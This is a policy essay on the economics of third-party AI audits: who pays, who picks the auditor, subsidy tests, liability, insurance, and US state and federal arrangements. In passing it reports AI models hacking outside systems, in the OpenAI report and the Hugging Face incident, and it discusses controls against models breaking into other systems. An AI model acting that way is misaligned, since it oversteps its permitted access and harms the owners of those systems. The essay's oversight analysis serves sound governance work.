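Even if outside audits are more honest than self-assessment, there may not be enough auditors to do them. The US defence department ran into this problem with its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which checks how well its contractors protect sensitive information. In the first phase, contractors could assess themselves. From November 10, 2026, many would have needed an outside assessment to win contracts.

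In July 2026 the department suspended that requirement. *Pentagon pauses the cyber audit rule that was pushing small suppliers out* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the department gave high costs and a shortage of assessors as reasons. According to SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026), government research suggested that the rule would drive many companies out of the defence industry. One estimate put the cost of compliance for small businesses at over $7 billion. Compliance can include improving security as well as paying an assessor.

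*The November 2026 CMMC Deadline and What to Expect*, by Continuum GRC, a company that sells compliance services, says that about 97 firms were authorised to assess more than 80,000 organisations. At 100 assessments per firm each year, one round would have taken over eight years. Using public money to pay contractors' assessment bills would not have added assessors in the short run, and might have raised their fees. Funding assessor training would have addressed the shortage more directly.

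The department later received more than 1,100 responses to its request for comments, and over half supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). Many came from contractors affected by the rule, who had an obvious reason to support a delay. EDUCAUSE, a higher education technology association, asked for more flexible requirements and better access to the department's own experts, as Cummings (2026) explains in *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review*. Free expert help is also a subsidy, one that would reduce the cost of compliance without paying for the assessment itself.

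For now, the department relies on self-assessments and checks by government staff. Its chief information officer wants the programme to depend less on assessments at a single point in time. Dependence on such assessments is also a problem for AI audits. In October the task force reviewing the programme outlined short- and medium-term changes, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). The department suspended the requirement before it took effect, so there has been no test of whether compulsory outside assessment makes contractors more secure.

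### What carries over to AI

Gujarat's reform would be easiest to copy for products such as sepsis systems, which can have many sellers and a fairly clear measure of accuracy. A health regulator could assign auditors at random, pay them from a common fund and repeat a fifth of their tests on the same patient records.

Random assignment would be less effective for the most advanced AI models because there are so few developers and auditors. Gujarat had 34 auditing firms in the second year of the experiment, and an auditor who annoyed one factory could find work at many others. If three auditors served five AI developers, each auditor would expect to deal with the same companies again and might hope to get other work from them. Duflo and colleagues suggest that reputation may encourage better audits in a concentrated market, but say American experience shows that reputation is not enough without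 oversight.

An auditor also needs time to learn how a complicated company works. Duflo and colleagues therefore suggest that assignments for such companies could last longer than a year. Mählmann's findings are a reason not to let them last indefinitely. One compromise would be a fixed term of perhaps three years for an auditor the developer did not choose and could not dismiss.

Fast-changing products make it harder to repeat an auditor's tests. In Gujarat, the second reading typically came ten days after the first, and a factory's equipment was unlikely to have changed much by then. An AI developer could update its model in that time, so it would need to keep an exact copy of the audited version, including its safety filters and settings, for a second team to test.

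The biggest difference is in measurement. Two teams can take water from the same pipe and measure the same pollutants, but there is no equally settled way to test whether a model could help someone attack a power grid, so two honest auditors may reach different conclusions. If their pay depended on agreeing with a second team, they might choose the method they expected the other team to use, even if a better one existed.

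Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal by Rahman for another way to check auditors, in which the overseer secretly changes something and sees whether the auditor reports it. For AI, the overseer could hide known faults in a test copy of a model. Suppose a careful auditor finds each fault 80% of the time and a careless one 20% of the time. If the overseer hides five faults and auditors must find at least three to pass, a careful auditor will pass about 94% of the time and a careless one about 6%, assuming each fault is found independently of the others. The hidden faults would have to resemble real ones, or auditors could learn to find only the artificial kind.

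Counting missed faults would also avoid the problem that made the Los Angeles results hard to interpret. Serious AI accidents may be too rare, or too clustered, to show within a few years whether audits prevent them. Missed faults and false passes are more common, so a trial could measure them sooner.

Such a trial could also isolate the effect of who pays. Every developer would have a randomly assigned auditor, with the same fee and the same checks, but half of the developers would pay for their audits through a common fund, and the government would pay for the other half's.

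## Harm to outsiders and the test for a public subsidy

Even if honest auditors examined every AI system and every buyer read their reports, few customers would pay extra to protect strangers. This is an argument for public action even where developers' safety signals work well. But public funding is only one form of public action, and some others cost taxpayers less.

### What customers leave out

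Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, model a developer whose customers understand the risk to themselves. These customers will pay at most the benefit they expect from the system minus the harm they expect it to do them.

For example, suppose a system is worth $100 to each user and does each user $20 of harm on average. The developer can charge $80. If each sale also does $150 of harm to other people, it leaves society $70 worse off, but the developer still profits from it.

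Developers may also ignore harm to each other. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race in which a catastrophe caused by any one AI company destroys every company's business. Each company counts the danger to its own business but not to its competitors', so one of three equal companies counts only a third of what the industry stands to lose. If the companies coordinated, they would count all of the industry's losses, but still not the public's.

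### Firms that cannot pay for a disaster

Courts can make a developer pay for the harm it does to outsiders, but only up to what it owns. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of damage. That person will treat the accident as if it would cost only $30,000.

As a result, a firm with few assets takes too little care and engages in activities it should avoid. Shavell's example is an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in damage.

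The lack of care is less severe under a negligence rule, because a firm that takes proper care owes nothing. Under strict liability, a firm is liable however careful it was, so care only makes a payout less likely.

Liability can fail even when the developer is rich. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that developers are more optimistic about their systems than the rest of society. In the example above, a developer that had to pay for the full $150 of outside harm should stop selling. If it believed that the harm would average $50, however, it would expect to keep $30 per sale and would keep selling. A regulator could instead charge a tax in advance, based on its own estimate of the harm. But the ideal tax also depends on what the developer believes, and developers would pretend to be pessimistic to pay less.

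### Safety spending along the supply chain

Many accidents are small enough for the firms involved to pay for, which gives these firms more reason to prevent them. Tsoy (2026) studies such accidents in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* and excludes catastrophic risks. In the paper, one company provides an AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to run chatbots. If a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers.

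The provider first decides how much safety training to give the model. It then bargains with each firm separately over a fee. Each firm can add safety training using its own data, and finally the firms compete for customers.

Each firm has a target for the total amount of safety training behind its product. If the provider has not already reached that target, the firm makes up the difference. The target is:

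(βbA/d)^(1/(1 + β))

Here d is the price of a unit of safety data, b is how much the firm saves by reducing accidents, and A is how strongly its profit depends on its costs. β measures how quickly extra data reduces accidents. If β is 1, a subsidy that cuts the price of data by 20% raises the target by about 12%.

A subsidy can therefore go to the wrong company. Suppose each firm's target is 100 units, the provider's training is worth 40 and each firm adds 60. If a subsidy leads the provider to supply 60, each firm will add only 40. The firms save money, but the chatbots are no safer. To improve safety, the government would have to subsidise the firms, or pay the provider enough to supply more than 100 units on its own. If the provider already supplies so much that the firms add nothing, subsidising the provider works better.

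Competition gives the firms a reason to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from its rivals. Tsoy's formulas give a target about 1.9 times the most profitable level for the industry in a market of five firms, if β is 1 and product similarity is 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. But adding firms also reduces each one's profit, which lowers the target.

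The provider may spend too little because it pays for all its safety training but receives only part of the benefit through its fees. If it captures half of the benefit through a flat subscription, it may collect only a quarter of the safety data that would be best for the industry. This assumes that quadrupling the provider's data doubles the data's value to the firms, which still add some data of their own. The firms would pay for more as a group, but each negotiates alone.

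Tsoy compares three kinds of policy. Audits that enforce a minimum standard increase safety spending without a subsidy, but they reduce profits. Higher fines for accidents have the same effects. If the standard is too strict, firms may stop using AI or the provider may leave the market. Subsidies increase both safety and profits, but someone has to fund them. Tsoy suggests taxing the companies in the market to recover part of a subsidy to the provider.

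The model also implies that moving existing liability from the firms to the provider would not affect safety, because the provider would raise its fees to cover the cost. This result would not hold if the provider or the firms could go bankrupt before paying.

Tsoy's model assumes that audits work perfectly and cost the regulator a fixed amount, so it cannot show whether a particular audit is worth paying for. Its results on competition also offer little reassurance about large disasters, because a travel agency loses few customers when someone else uses the same AI model to attack a power grid.

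### What the money should pay for

A subsidy can pay for safety itself as well as for audits. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) model competing developers who divide their spending between safety and performance, and ask how the price of computing affects that split. A follow-up, *Roles for third parties in promoting safe AI innovation*, compares several ways for an outside body to encourage safety.

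It ranks general subsidies for computing lowest, because developers can spend them on anything. Subsidies restricted to safety research rank higher. The most effective policies can be subsidies for developers certified as meeting a safety threshold, or penalties for those who fail to meet it.

One likely reason for this ranking is that developers can redirect their own safety spending when they receive a grant. Suppose a developer already spends $10 million on safety and receives a $4 million grant for safety research. It could shift $3 million of its own safety budget to performance, so safety spending would rise by only $1 million. If the grant instead required a level of safety that costs $14 million to achieve, the developer could not shift that money and still qualify.

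The certificate in this scheme depends on how safe the developer will be after it receives the money. The follow-up paper warns against picking developers just because they already look safer, since they might become less careful once subsidized, and the others might respond recklessly. It also suggests that developers could welcome penalties. If each would like to be careful but fears that its rivals will neglect safety, a penalty that binds everyone makes it less risky to be careful.

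*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) finds that rewarding developers who follow safety rules may speed up development, although the developers still make safe choices. *Safe AI Made in the EU* (2024), a policy brief from the German economic research institute ZEW, proposes paying developers when they reach safety milestones set in advance. All these schemes except the general subsidy require someone to check what the developer did with the money or what it achieved. A larger reward also gives the developer more to gain by deceiving the auditor.

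### A test for subsidising an audit

The test for whether the audit itself is worth subsidising uses four quantities. A is the cost of the audit, and G is the developer's gain from it, such as profit from extra sales. H is the gain to everyone else, including harm that outsiders avoid and benefits that customers do not pay for. S is the subsidy.

The cost of public funds, λ, is the extra loss to the economy from raising one dollar of tax, for instance because people work or invest less. This section assumes λ is 0.3, or 30 cents per dollar.

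A subsidy must pass two conditions:

1. G < A. Otherwise the developer would buy the audit anyway.
2. G + H > A + λS. The total benefit must exceed the cost of the audit plus the damage done by the tax.

The subsidy's only cost to society is the loss from raising the money, because the payment itself is a transfer from taxpayers to the developer. Meunier and Ponssard (2017) study a similar problem, in which a government with scarce funds decides how to subsidise a risky project, and they too justify support by the project's benefits to others.

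Suppose an audit costs $2 million, the developer gains $1.5 million from it and others gain $1 million. The developer will not buy the audit without help, but a subsidy of $500,000 is just enough to persuade it. The total benefit is then $2.5 million. The audit costs $2 million and raising the subsidy through taxes costs society another $150,000, so the net gain to society is $350,000.

If the developer instead gains $2.5 million from the audit, it will pay the full $2 million without help. The subsidy then transfers $500,000 from taxpayers to the developer without producing an additional audit, and the economy loses $150,000.

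When the subsidy is just large enough to persuade the developer, the second condition becomes:

H > (1 + λ)(A − G)

In the example, the audit has to be worth more than $650,000 to others. The government does not need to know the audit's total value, but it does need to know how far the developer is from paying for it.

It is hard to find out which developers would go without an audit if they received no subsidy, because every developer has a reason to say that it cannot afford one. Suppose some applicants gain $1.5 million from an audit and others gain $2.5 million, and the government gives each of them $500,000. Only the first group would otherwise have gone without an audit. The government gains $350,000 from each applicant in that group and loses $150,000 on each in the second, so the programme breaks even if 30% of the recipients are in the first group.

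The government must also consider where G comes from. If $500,000 of the developer's gain is profit taken from a competitor whose system is just as good, the competitor's loss must be subtracted from H. The total benefit in the example then falls to $2 million, less than the $2.15 million cost.

Paying the whole bill is also harder to justify than paying part of it. If the state pays the full $2 million, the tax costs the economy another $600,000, so the total cost of $2.6 million exceeds the benefits of $2.5 million. Full public funding would pass the test if it made the audit reliable enough to raise H above $1.1 million. But if the improvement came from letting an independent body choose the auditor, the developer could still pay most of the bill.

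### Mandates, levies and liability on the same numbers

To compare subsidies with other policies, suppose the audit cuts the chance of a $100 million disaster from 2% to 1%. All the victims would be outsiders, so H is again $1 million on average.

The table shows each group's gain or loss compared with having no policy, in millions of dollars. The levy pays for the whole audit and loses ten cents for every dollar it raises, because it is a kind of tax on developers. Liability is strict. The figures leave out enforcement and legal costs.

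| Policy | Developer | Others | Taxpayers | Total | Total if the developer would buy the audit anyway (G = 2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidy of $500,000 | 0 | +1 | −0.65 | +0.35 | −0.15 |
| State pays the whole bill | +1.5 | +1 | −2.6 | −0.1 | −0.6 |
| Mandate at the developer's expense | −0.5 | +1 | 0 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Industry levy | −0.7 | +1 | 0 | +0.3 | −0.2 |
| Liability, developer has $100 million | −1.5 | +2 | 0 | +0.5 | 0 |
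| Liability, developer has $30 million | −0.6 | +0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The mandate does better than the subsidy because it needs no tax money, and it costs nothing extra when the developer would have bought the audit anyway. But its advantage is only $150,000 per audit, which the cost of enforcement could cancel out. A mandate can also force developers to buy audits that are not worth having. If auditing a simple product costs $2 million and is worth $200,000 to the developer and $300,000 to others, a mandate wastes $1.5 million. A $500,000 subsidy would do no damage here because the developer would turn it down.

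The levy does slightly worse than the subsidy in this example because it raises the full $2 million instead of only the $500,000 shortfall, even though each dollar it raises costs the economy less. A levy that covered only the shortfall would do better than both.

Liability works as well as the mandate if the developer can pay for the disaster. The audit then saves the developer $1 million in expected damages and brings in $1.5 million, so the developer buys it. A developer with $30 million would save only $300,000 in expected damages. Its total gain of $1.8 million is less than the cost of the audit, so it skips the audit. It would need at least $50 million for strict liability to change its decision.

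A negligence rule could solve the problem in this case. If courts treated the audit as proof of proper care, the developer with $30 million would escape all liability by buying one. That would save it $600,000 and bring its total gain to $2.1 million. But courts would have to decide which audits were good enough, and developers would have little reason to do more than the courts required.

Ball (2025) proposes another exchange, in which developers could choose to have a private body certify them, under government oversight, and in return would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. In the example, protection worth just over $500,000 would persuade the developer to buy the audit without any tax money. Some of that value would come from victims, who could no longer sue the developer. The developer would also have less reason to prevent misuse that the certificate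 did not cover.

A government may still choose a subsidy because it cannot get a better policy through the courts or the legislature. Driesen and Popp (2025), in *The Law and Economics of Subsidies*, describe a case in American climate policy. Economists see several drawbacks to relying mainly on subsidies to cut emissions, but Congress passed large subsidies for green technology after the Supreme Court ruled against a plan to limit power plants' emissions through trading.

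### Small entrants

An audit mandate is hardest on a new company with little profit. Suppose an entrant makes a profit of $400,000 a year without an audit, and the audit would cost it $500,000 more than it gains from being audited. If the entrant cannot raise its prices, it will leave the market.

A grant of just over $100,000 would keep the entrant in the market, at a cost of about $130,000 including the loss from taxation. But the audited system would still have a 1% chance of causing a $100 million disaster, an expected harm of $1 million. The grant is therefore worthwhile only if the entrant's customers would lose more than about $1.13 million if it left. Exempting the entrant from the mandate would cost taxpayers less but leave outsiders facing the full $2 million of expected harm.

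A levy based on revenue is easier on small companies. Suppose ten developers need audits costing $20 million in total, and one of them has 1% of the industry's revenue. It would pay $200,000 for an audit that brings it $1.5 million, and the larger developers would cover most of the audit's cost. A flat levy of $2 million each would be as hard on the small developer as the mandate.

Companies sometimes set up shared inspection voluntarily. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes an association that more than 20 entrepreneurs founded to inspect and insure steam boilers. The association became the first of Germany's TÜV inspection bodies. A boiler explosion would usually wreck the owner's factory, so the members had a strong private reason to pay. AI developers might likewise fund audits of dangers to their own businesses, but for harm that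 falls mostly on outsiders, the levy would probably have to be compulsory.

### Can insurers do the job?

Compulsory insurance can make a developer take into account harm that it could not afford to pay for. Suppose the developer with $30 million has to buy $100 million of cover. A premium that exactly covers the expected harm would be $2 million without an audit and $1 million with one. The audit then saves the developer $1 million in premiums and brings in $1.5 million, so it is worth buying.

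This works only if the insurer charges audited developers less. If all developers pay the same premium, the audit is again worth only $1.5 million to the developer, which no longer risks losing its own $30 million. Shavell shows that compulsory insurance can reduce care in this situation. The insurer therefore needs a reliable way to tell how careful the developer is, which an audit could provide.

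Insurers have influenced safety in other industries. Tomei and colleagues describe how owners of commercial property responded to higher premiums with improvements such as new roofs. They think AI is harder to insure because insurers can't easily assess opaque systems and many companies use the same underlying models. A single fault could lead to claims from all of them at once. One possible answer is catastrophe bonds, which pay investors a return for taking on the risk of extreme losses.

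Researchers disagree about whether insurers will make AI safer. LawAI, a research organisation that studies AI law, cites an article by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who doubt that insurers will set prices in a way that encourages developers to reduce risk. LawAI is more hopeful, but argues that policymakers will need to intervene. Cover may also be hard to find. Guerreiro and colleagues point to recent efforts by major insurers to exclude AI from companies' liability policies. If insurance is compulsory and no insurer will offer the required cover, the requirement amounts to a ban on the activity that must be insured.

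A government could instead require developers to have a minimum amount of money, but this could exclude small companies worth keeping. In Shavell's example, a chemical plant might cause millions of dollars of damage but causes only about $100,000 on average. Requiring the owner to have $2 million would exclude some firms that could easily pay for the average harm. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) repeats this concern about both kinds of requirement.

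### Someone has to act on the result

These calculations assume that the audit reduces harm by $1 million, but an audit only produces information. The harm falls if the developer repairs the system, customers refuse to buy it or a regulator keeps it off the market. In the example, the subsidy is justified only if H, the reduction in harm, exceeds $650,000. If someone acts on only half of the problems the audit finds, H is $500,000, which is too little to justify the subsidy.

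In Gujarat, for instance, honest audits hardly changed the factories that the regulator was unlikely to punish.

In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, the best policy for a risky system is therefore to require a trial on a limited number of users, after which the regulator either approves the system or orders the developer to withdraw it. The regulator does not need to know what the developer believes about the risk, and the policy still works when the developer could not pay for the damage. An earlier version of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) found that neither compulsory testing nor regulatory approval was enough, but that testing combined with liability came close to the best outcome if tests were cheap. In both versions, compulsory testing is not enough on its own.

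Developers may also respond to greater safety by taking more risks. In the main scenario, Gan assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe. Making safety research 25% more productive would cut this to 63% if the companies kept the same pace, but they speed up, and the chance falls only to 66%. Across the cases with more productive safety research, speeding up cancels between 26% and 34% of the improvement. If a third of the audit's benefit were lost this way, H would drop to about $670,000, barely enough to justify the subsidy.

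The power to block a sale also does not help with a model that the developer keeps for itself, like the one in the Hugging Face incident. To act on an audit of such a model, a regulator would need authority over how the company trains it and uses it internally.

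## Who pays under current AI laws, pledges and proposals

By December 2026, six large American companies had promised to hire outside auditors for their most advanced AI models, and Illinois had passed a law that will require the biggest developers to do so every year. In both cases the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Taxpayers also fund some testing, mainly through government institutes. The table compares four arrangements that companies have agreed to or governments have set up.

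| | Who pays | Who picks the auditor or tester | Who sees the findings | What can follow a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The developer | The developer | A committee of the developer's board | The committee should make sure the company fixes the problem |
| Illinois law (audits from 2028) | The developer | The developer, within rules on conflicts of interest | The state and the public, in a redacted copy | Fines if the developer broke the law |
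| US government testing before release | Mostly taxpayers | The government | The government and the developer | Advice, but no power under a June 2026 order to block the release |
| Evaluations by the EU's AI Office | Mostly taxpayers | The AI Office | The AI Office and the developer | Orders to fix, restrict or withdraw the model, and fines |

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI business signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's new name for AI. September reports list Musk's business as xAI and December reports list it as SpaceX, but the signatory did not change. Musk had announced in May that xAI would become part of SpaceX, according to China Daily's *Musk says xAI to no longer operate as separate company* (2026).

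The accord has four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, both in training and in use. They cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
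3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone above and makes sure the company acts on them.

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. But the signatories accepted that governments might eventually turn the measures into law. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the accord as only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility.

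On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, it is not enough for staff to notice a danger. The outside auditor and the board committee are supposed to make such warnings harder to ignore.

The accord originally had no deadlines, but the companies agreed on some when they met the administration's AI task force on December 3. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By December 31, each company should form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (The Jerusalem Post) quotes the White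 House as saying the companies will also "aim" to hold a board committee meeting by then to review compliance.

The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Companies must hire them a month before the minimum standards are due, so an auditor may agree on a fee and scope without knowing what it will be checking. A company that had not already started looking has only four weeks to find an auditor, which favours firms it already knows.

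### What the accord leaves open

Desai objects that the accord does not define who is qualified to assess a developer, what makes an assessor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could both hire an external auditor, with one paying $50,000 for a review of its written policies and the other paying $1 million for months of testing.

An auditor might also have helped design the controls it is now judging. Desai wants auditors to disclose commercial relationships before they start, follow defined criteria and have someone else review the quality of their work. She adds that technical evaluators and traditional auditors have different skills, and neither group is automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system.

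Another problem is that the accord only provides for the auditor to report to the board committee. Strictly speaking, a report that never leaves the company is not a third-party audit, because people outside the company, such as hospitals, regulators and possible victims, would know that an audit had taken place but not what it found.

Even so, the accord could make developers' own signals more informative. When a developer publishes no audit, buyers usually can't tell whether it got a bad result or was never audited. Once all six companies have publicly promised to hire an auditor, the second explanation is less plausible. If three of them publish full reports in 2027, customers can reasonably suspect that the other three are hiding bad results. This depends on customers noticing which companies have published, and on the published audits being broad enough to compare.

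The accord is also cheap for taxpayers and took effect without a long fight in Congress. At the signing, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave the commercial argument for it: "Safety is how trust is earned." But safety earns a company trust only if outsiders can see the evidence for it.

The signatories can afford to pay. Basu reports that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, and that Anthropic was aiming for more than $2 trillion. Even at $1 million each, audits for all six companies would cost $6 million. A subsidy for these audits would fail the first condition of the subsidy test, because the companies have already agreed to buy them. To meet it, public money would have to fund something the accord does not provide, such as a deeper audit or a second team to check the auditor's work.

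### Illinois makes audits compulsory

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on July 6, 2026. DLA Piper (2026) notes that it closely resembles earlier laws in California and New York but, unlike them, requires an audit. The Illinois House passed it 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). The act takes effect in January 2027, but the audit requirement starts on January 1, 2028.

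According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the requirement applies to companies that develop the most advanced models and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A basic audit, at an estimated $300,000 to $600,000, would cost such a company at most 0.12% of its revenue. The threshold spares small companies that the cost of an audit might drive out of the market. However, a new company could raise billions from investors and train a dangerous model without needing an audit, because it would not yet have much revenue.

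Under Illinois's rules, the developer hires the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). These rules prevent a developer from paying for a good verdict, but they don't stop an auditor from being lenient in the hope of winning next year's contract. Gujarat's rules on certification and rotation did not prevent such leniency either.

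Publication requirements are stronger in Illinois than under the accord. The auditor's report must explain each way the developer departed from its obligations. The developer must then publish a redacted copy and send it to the state within 30 days, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). A developer therefore cannot hire several auditors and withhold every unfavorable report, though it could still consult several firms before choosing one.

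The audit mainly checks whether a developer complies with the law and with its own safety framework, and a framework that promises little is easy to comply with. The law limits this by requiring the framework to cover certain subjects, including cybersecurity, catastrophic risks and the risks of models that the company uses only internally. Covering internal models matters because the main model in the Hugging Face attack was not for sale. But a developer can still write a vague rule on each subject and get a clean report.

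The law also makes it easier to give an auditor early access. In the version the state Senate passed, Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*, a developer does not "deploy" a model by giving an outsider access mainly for research or evaluation. An auditor can therefore test a model before release without triggering the reporting duties that come with deployment.

### Are the Illinois fines large enough?

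Only the Illinois attorney general can enforce the law, and private citizens cannot sue under it. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

These fines are probably large enough to make developers buy an audit, because a first fine could exceed the estimated price of a basic audit and the state would quickly notice a missing report. But they are much too small to stop a developer from breaking an important safety promise. If releasing a model early is worth $50 million, a developer that is certain to be caught and fined $3 million still nets $47 million. The attorney general might count several violations, but it would take 17 maximum fines to cancel the $50 million gain.

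Publicity may be the larger penalty, because customers, insurers and courts in other cases could use an audit report that described a broken promise. How much they learn will depend on how much the developer is allowed to redact. Under the law, some of the information the state receives is also exempt from public records requests.

Illinois will also charge developers proportional fees to cover the cost of running the law, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. The fees amount to a small industry levy, though they pay for administration and not the audits. A state with such a levy could raise it slightly to pay a second team to repeat a sample of each auditor's tests. Such checks were an important part of the reform in Gujarat.

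*Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Bramwell, 2026) presents the objection that the law depends on a profession that does not exist. Lawmakers amended the bill to clarify what qualifications auditors need, partly in response to Anthropic and the state's emergency management agency. The delay until 2028 also gives firms time to hire and train staff, but it means that nobody can yet say whether the audits will find much.

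### California decides who may call themselves an auditor

In September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws about AI auditors. SB 813 creates a framework for "independent verification organisations" that assess AI systems. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity (Fox-Sowell, 2026, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*).

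Under SB 813, a state agency brings together working groups to write the standards and procedures for these organisations. AB 1405 bans anyone not on the registry from offering or carrying out an AI audit, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Virginia's legislature has asked a commission to recommend how the state should license auditors, and could consider a bill in early 2027.

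These laws regulate the auditor, but the customer would normally still pay for the audit. That customer will usually be the developer, who can choose any approved firm. The state pays to write the standards and run the registry, unless it recovers the money through fees. This costs much less than paying for audits, and one set of standards can serve every developer and customer in the state.

California's approach could fill part of the gap that Desai identified. The White House accord doesn't define independence, but several companies that signed it are headquartered in California. If their auditors work there, those auditors may eventually have to register and meet the state's definition.

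Registration is weak evidence of how hard an auditor works on a particular job. It can also reduce the number of auditors. If a state approves only three firms and ten developers need reports by the same date, the firms can charge more and take on more work than they can do well. The American defence department suspended its requirement for outside security assessments partly because there were too few assessors. California would have to balance strict entry rules against the need for enough auditors.

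The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that supported the laws, compares AI auditors to accounting firms, which it argues put their reputations at stake. Its example is Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving the accounts of the energy company Enron. The collapse is evidence that a scandal can destroy an auditor, but that threat did not prevent the scandal. Enron's problems also came to light within a few years, whereas an auditor who misses a rare AI danger may never be found out.

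### A shared fund and an independent matchmaker

Developers could also pay into a common fund and let someone else choose the auditors. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit auditing firms, collect fees from the industry and assign the auditors. Because developers would not hire their own auditors, auditors would not have to please them to get more work.

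The proposal includes two of the main elements of the Gujarat reform, neutral assignment and central payment. It would do more than Illinois or California to protect auditors from the companies they examine. It is also meant to give new auditing firms a steady income.

But the fees would be voluntary, which makes the fund harder to sustain. Suppose ten developers each need a $2 million audit and share the $20 million bill in proportion to revenue. A developer with 40% of the industry's revenue would pay $8 million. It could save $6 million by leaving and hiring its own auditor for $2 million. The other nine would then share an $18 million bill. If the largest of them had a third of their combined revenue, it would owe $6 million and could also save money by leaving, so the fund could lose its biggest contributors one after another.

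Charging each developer a flat $2 million would remove that problem but would not help small developers. The government would probably need to make the levy compulsory to get large companies to support small ones.

A voluntary fund can still attract developers if customers trust its audits more. In an earlier example, a developer did not buy an audit because it cost $2 million and would have brought in only $1.5 million. If neutral assignment of auditors made the report more convincing and raised that gain to $2.3 million, the developer would join without a subsidy. Careless developers would probably stay out, and customers might notice their absence. Buyers would be better informed, but developers would still have little reason to pay for tests that mainly protect people other than their customers.

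The Federation of American Scientists prefers audits by government-supervised private auditors to audits by a government agency. It argues that two Supreme Court cases have weakened federal agencies. Since *Loper Bright* (2024), courts no longer defer to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear laws. *Slaughter* concerned the president's power to dismiss the heads of independent agencies.

The clearinghouse would be a federal body, though, so it could face the same political pressure. An administration might push it to withdraw a critical auditor's accreditation or to send a friendly auditor to a favoured company. Congress could reduce this risk by writing the assignment rule into law. Officials would have less room to interfere if a public lottery picked the auditor than if a manager did.

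### Government testing in the United States and Britain

In June 2026, Trump signed an order that lets developers give national security agencies early access to their models with the strongest cyberattack abilities. The reviews are voluntary and last up to 30 days, and the order gives the government no power to approve or block a release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

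Voluntary testing gives the government information it could not easily buy, such as how a model performs against secret networks. The developer gets free expert advice and can fix problems before release, but it can decline testing if it expects a bad result.

A stronger proposal would make testing by the US government's AI centre compulsory before release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the centre could not block a release, and that the developer could go ahead if the centre missed a deadline. The requirement's effectiveness would therefore be limited by the centre's staff and tools.

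Suppose five developers each submit four major models a year, and each test takes a team six weeks. One team could complete about eight tests a year, so 12 of the 20 models would go on sale without a full test. Three teams could cover all 20 if the developers spread out their releases, but developers tend to release models close together, so the centre might need more teams.

At the estimated price of a basic audit, 20 tests would cost between $6 million and $12 million, or 60% to 120% of the centre's allocation for the year. Without a larger budget, compulsory testing would be mostly a formality. But $12 million is a small sum for a national government, so money need not be a serious obstacle if Congress wants the tests done.

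The Institute for Security and Technology argues that with only about five leading developers, the government could do the assessments itself, perhaps faster and more independently than a new private industry could. This conflicts with the Federation of American Scientists' view of agencies. They disagree partly about whether it is worse that a private auditor may fear losing a client or that a government tester may fear angering a minister or president. Both risks are real, and having both kinds of auditor assess the same model would make it harder for either to hide a serious problem.

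Britain's AI Security Institute also depends on agreements with developers for access to unreleased models. It has no general legal power to demand a model or stop its release.

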